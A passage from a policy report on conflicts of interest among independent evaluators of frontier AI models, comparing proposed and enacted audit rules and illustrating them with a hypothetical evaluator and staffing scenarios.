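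A former job fits the phrase less well. Salary that a former employee has already received gives her no continuing interest in the company, but a deferred bonus or unvested shares would, because she could still lose them. The phrase therefore probably covers what a lab still owes her, but not her loyalty to old colleagues or pride in a safeguard she designed.

It is unclear what financial independence means even for fees. If labs pay for their own audits, as companies do in financial auditing, it cannot mean that auditors take no money from the labs they audit, so someone has to decide how much money, and from which sources, is too much.

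Financial regulators addressed this kind of uncertainty with detailed rules, such as the one-year rule in section 8, which specifies the jobs and the hours of audit work that count. Illinois has until 2028 to provide similar detail. Kalkar and colleagues' summary does not identify any body that would designate auditors under SB 315. Without such a body, the lab and its auditor, which would both want the auditor to qualify, might be the first to decide whether it does.

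### Personal ties under each rule

The next table includes only specific rules about people, not general requirements to be independent. An empty cell means that the accounts cited above mention no such rule for that measure. For the EU panel, it means only that Article 68 contains no such rule.

| Measure | Former job | Next job | Direct shares | Indirect shares | Family | Disclosure | Who enforces |
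|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | | | Recusal from that company | | Recusal if a close relative holds direct shares | Potential conflicts | Organisations that adopt it |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Cooling-off period | Cooling-off period | None for lead auditors | Disclosure by lead auditors | | Public registers | A proposed "auditor of auditors" |
| Illinois SB 315 | | | | | | | |
| California SB 813 | | | | | | | Government Operations Agency |
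| California AB 1405 | | | | | | | Government Operations Agency |
| Ohio HB 628 | | | | | | | Attorney General |
| FRONTIER AI Act | | | | | | | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, Article 68 | | | | | | Public declaration of interests | AI Office |

The most detailed rules about people are in AEF-1, which is voluntary, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is a proposal. The agencies responsible for the state and federal schemes could make parts of either one binding by adopting them as licence conditions. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of the bills already rely on existing guidance because there are no settled standards for AI evaluators.

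### One evaluator under every rule

Suppose an evaluator called Nadia left Anthropic eight months ago and joined an evaluation nonprofit. She still owns vested Anthropic shares, and her husband works at the company. OpenAI has just offered her a job, and she has not replied. The nonprofit is about to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Rule | May she test Anthropic's model? | May she test OpenAI's model? | May she test Google DeepMind's model? |
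|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No, because of her shares | The rule on shares allows it, but she should disclose the offer | Yes, with disclosure |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Not as lead auditor, but possibly in a narrow technical role | Depends on the scope and length of the cooling-off period | Depends on the scope and length of the cooling-off period |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not, if the test applies to individuals | Unclear | Probably |
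| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on how the state defines independence | Same | Same |
| Ohio HB 628, if passed | Doubtful, if the test applies to individuals | Also doubtful, because the test covers the whole industry | Also doubtful |
| FRONTIER AI Act, if passed | Depends on the licence conditions | Same | Same |
| EU scientific panel | Probably not while she owns the shares | Probably not, because members must be independent of every provider | Probably not |

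Even if Nadia sold her Anthropic shares, AEF-1 might still bar her from testing the company's model, because her husband may own shares too. If neither of them owned any, the rule on shares would no longer apply, but the family would still depend on his Anthropic salary. His job could be at risk if one of her findings led Anthropic to lose a major customer. AEF-1's general duty to manage conflicts could cover this, but her employer would have to decide what to do.

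Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, whether Nadia's former job mattered would depend on the length of the cooling-off period. She left eight months ago, so a six-month period would be over, but a one-year period would have four months left. If a long period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent lab employees work as subcontractors on a specific technical task, with someone else leading the audit. Nadia could then examine one safeguard, for example, but not write the overall conclusion.

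OpenAI's job offer is her most recent tie and probably the most tempting, but AEF-1's rule on shares does not cover it. An evaluation nonprofit could adopt the federal rule on job negotiations (see section 7), but it should not make recusal automatic when an offer arrives. Otherwise a lab could remove a troublesome evaluator from its tests by offering her a job she did not want. Federal ethics rules avoid this by letting an official reject an unsolicited approach and carry on working.

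A cooling-off period could delay Nadia's start at OpenAI if she accepted the offer. Declining it would remove most of the conflict of interest, though she might still hope for a better offer next year.

**Google DeepMind.** Nadia has no direct tie to this lab, unlike the other two, so most of the rules would either let her test its model or leave the question open. But her Anthropic shares give her a reason to be harsh. If she owns $2 million of them, a damaging report on Google's model that raised Anthropic's value by 1% would gain her $20,000. An industry-wide rule such as Ohio's could address this conflict, but a rule that covers only ties to the evaluated company would not.

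A sensible employer would keep Nadia off the Anthropic test. It would also keep her off the OpenAI test until she had rejected OpenAI's offer. It could assign her to the Google DeepMind test if it disclosed her shares and a colleague with no stake in any lab wrote the conclusion. These limits are stricter than AEF-1's rule on shares but would still let the employer use some of her knowledge.

### What stricter rules would cost

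The supply of evaluators limits how strict the rules can be. Consider an invented testing team of eight people:

- One left Anthropic eight months ago and owns Anthropic shares.
- One left OpenAI three years ago and owns OpenAI shares.
- One is married to an OpenAI employee who owns shares in the company.
- One left OpenAI five months ago and owns no shares.
- Two left labs several years ago and have no remaining ties.
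- Two have never had any connection with a lab.

| Rule | Left to test Anthropic | Left to test OpenAI | Left to test Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct shares in the lab being tested, held personally or by close family | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| The same, plus a one-year wait before testing a former employer | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| No shares in any lab, including family holdings, and no lab job in the past year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
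| No past or present connection with any lab | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rules that restrict only connections with the lab being tested leave at least five eligible people for every job. A ban on connections with any lab leaves two, who would each have to test every model. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such a ban would probably be "both impractical and undesirable".

Even a moderate rule can leave a team without a skill it needs. If the OpenAI test needed a specialist in cyber attacks, and the team's only two were the people who had left OpenAI, the second rule would leave five evaluators, none with that skill. The organisation would have to borrow an expert, delay the test or run a weaker one. Recusal would protect the team's independence but make it less able to find a dangerous flaw.

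Long waits also waste knowledge, because what a recruit knows about a lab goes out of date quickly (see section 5). Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker suggesting that leading labs release a model about every two months, so a one-year wait would span about six releases.

The number of evaluators held back by a waiting period grows with the number of people who move. If ten researchers a year left labs to become evaluators, and each had to wait a year before testing any model, ten would be waiting at any one time. A six-month wait would reduce that to five. If the wait applied only to their former employers' models, all ten could start testing other labs' models immediately.

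New laws will increase demand for the same experienced evaluators. With five large developers, the annual audits Illinois requires would total five a year, and the six-monthly assessments proposed in the FRONTIER AI Act would total ten. If each assessment took four evaluators three months, ten would take 120 person-months, or ten people working full-time for a year. The field as a whole could manage that, but it would be difficult if most of the experienced candidates were in cooling-off periods or had to recuse themselves.

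The evidence in section 7 supports restrictions around a future job more strongly than long waiting periods after a past one. It suggests evaluators should worry more about someone testing OpenAI's models who is considering a job there than about a tester who left OpenAI two years ago and sold her stock.

### Ways to keep more experts available

**Paid cooling-off periods** would reduce the income people lose while waiting to start a new job. British departments can already consider paying former officials who have to wait (see section 4). If ten evaluators each received $250,000 for a year's wait, the total would be $2.5 million, which is a small sum for the labs but about a quarter of CAISI's annual budget.

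An evaluator who received a year's pay from a lab would have another reason to be grateful to it. A shared fund would avoid this. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that companies would contribute to, but none of its five budget accounts is for people waiting to change jobs. Legislators could add such an account. They would also need to prevent abuse, since an evaluator might pretend to seek a lab job to get a paid year off.

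**Mixed teams** can use a former lab employee's knowledge without giving her control of the verdict. One safeguard is to have a lead auditor with no stake in the company plan the work and sign the findings. Brundage and colleagues recognise that this auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work. They suggest that requiring a signature would help, and cite evidence that a similar requirement improved results in financial auditing. The safeguard would work best if the lead auditor knew enough to challenge the former employee.

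Companies considering a merger use a related method, in which a "clean team" sees the other company's confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict. An evaluation organisation could let one group examine Anthropic's unreleased model and keep that group out of its work on OpenAI. This would limit how much any one departing employee knew about rival labs, but a team of eight would be hard to split in two.

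Several organisations could also share an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional services firm could work with a specialist evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would allow shared audits if one organisation remained accountable for the result. The larger firm could supply people who have never worked at the labs, but it might have commercial ties of its own, as Accenture does through its partnership with Anthropic (section 5).

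Public registers of interests would let outsiders see ties that an organisation had judged too small to require recusal. They also preserve more expertise than a ban, because people can keep working. Charnock and colleagues consider it particularly important to disclose and manage conflicts proportionately in this field, because so many experts have links to the labs.

Registers have to be up to date to be useful. Before accepting a client, and again every year, American financial audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that may reasonably bear on their independence. They must also discuss the possible effects and confirm that they are independent. If Nadia made her annual declaration in January and her job offer arrived in February, the declaration would miss it. She would need to report the offer to her employer within days, but it could go on the public register after she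 had decided what to do.

Publication also reduces people's privacy. A register that listed Nadia's shares by value would reveal her wealth, and an entry about her husband would expose someone who had never agreed to become a public figure. Listing the shares in broad value bands and stating that "a close relative works for the company" would give readers most of what they needed. Disclosure may also make an organisation complacent about the ties it has disclosed.

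**Training evaluators outside the labs** is the slowest remedy, but the only one that would increase the number of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate, with practical tests of whether candidates can design an evaluation, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Evaluators might have to renew it periodically, as some privacy professionals do every two years. An organisation could keep its IVO status only if its staff held current certificates.

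No institution awards such a certificate yet, and there are no agreed criteria for it. If today's evaluators wrote the exam, candidates who think as they do might score higher, which would make the shared outlook described in section 1 harder to change. Trainees would also need practice on frontier models. They could learn many of the techniques on publicly downloadable models, but not how to examine a lab's private records or question its engineers. Kalkar and colleagues' fund would pay for training and for newcomers to the field, but labs would still have to grant access.

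**A central body that assigns evaluators** would stop labs from choosing the ones they expected to be lenient. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal it would work as follows:

1. A designation body, which may or may not be part of government, decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kinds of work.
2. Qualified organisations bid for an assessment by submitting a plan of how they would carry it out.
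3. An independent committee checks the bids for expertise, security, staffing and conflicts of interest, and compares prices only among those that meet the standard.
4. The committee assigns the work by competition or rotation. Its own members serve fixed terms, disclose their conflicts and stand aside where necessary.
5. The lab may object if it can document a conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it cannot pick a replacement.
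6. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

Such a committee could also make recusal easier. If a nonprofit's only two cyber specialists had both worked for OpenAI, the committee could give them the Anthropic test and another organisation the OpenAI test. A small evaluator could not easily arrange that swap alone. The committee would need to know who would do the work, because an organisation can be free of conflicts when it bids and then assign someone like Nadia.

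Assigning auditors to labs would make a mild report less likely to win repeat business, but no less likely to lead to a job at the lab. The lab would still see which evaluators were skilled or agreeable and could recruit them afterwards.

The assigning body's staff might hope for jobs at the IVOs, a risk section 8 described for the people who check evaluators. Both federal proposals would give licensing to the Commerce Department or to CAISI, which is part of it, so elected officials could also try to influence the choice of evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the licensing body from political changes, funding cuts and government limits on pay. The pay limits matter because the body would compete with both the labs and the evaluators for people who understand the work.

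These remedies do little about what an evaluator remembers after leaving. SecureBio keeps some test tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. This comparison could expose the kind of leak described in section 8, but a former employee who knew both sets of tasks could defeat it, so it works only if few people see the private tasks.
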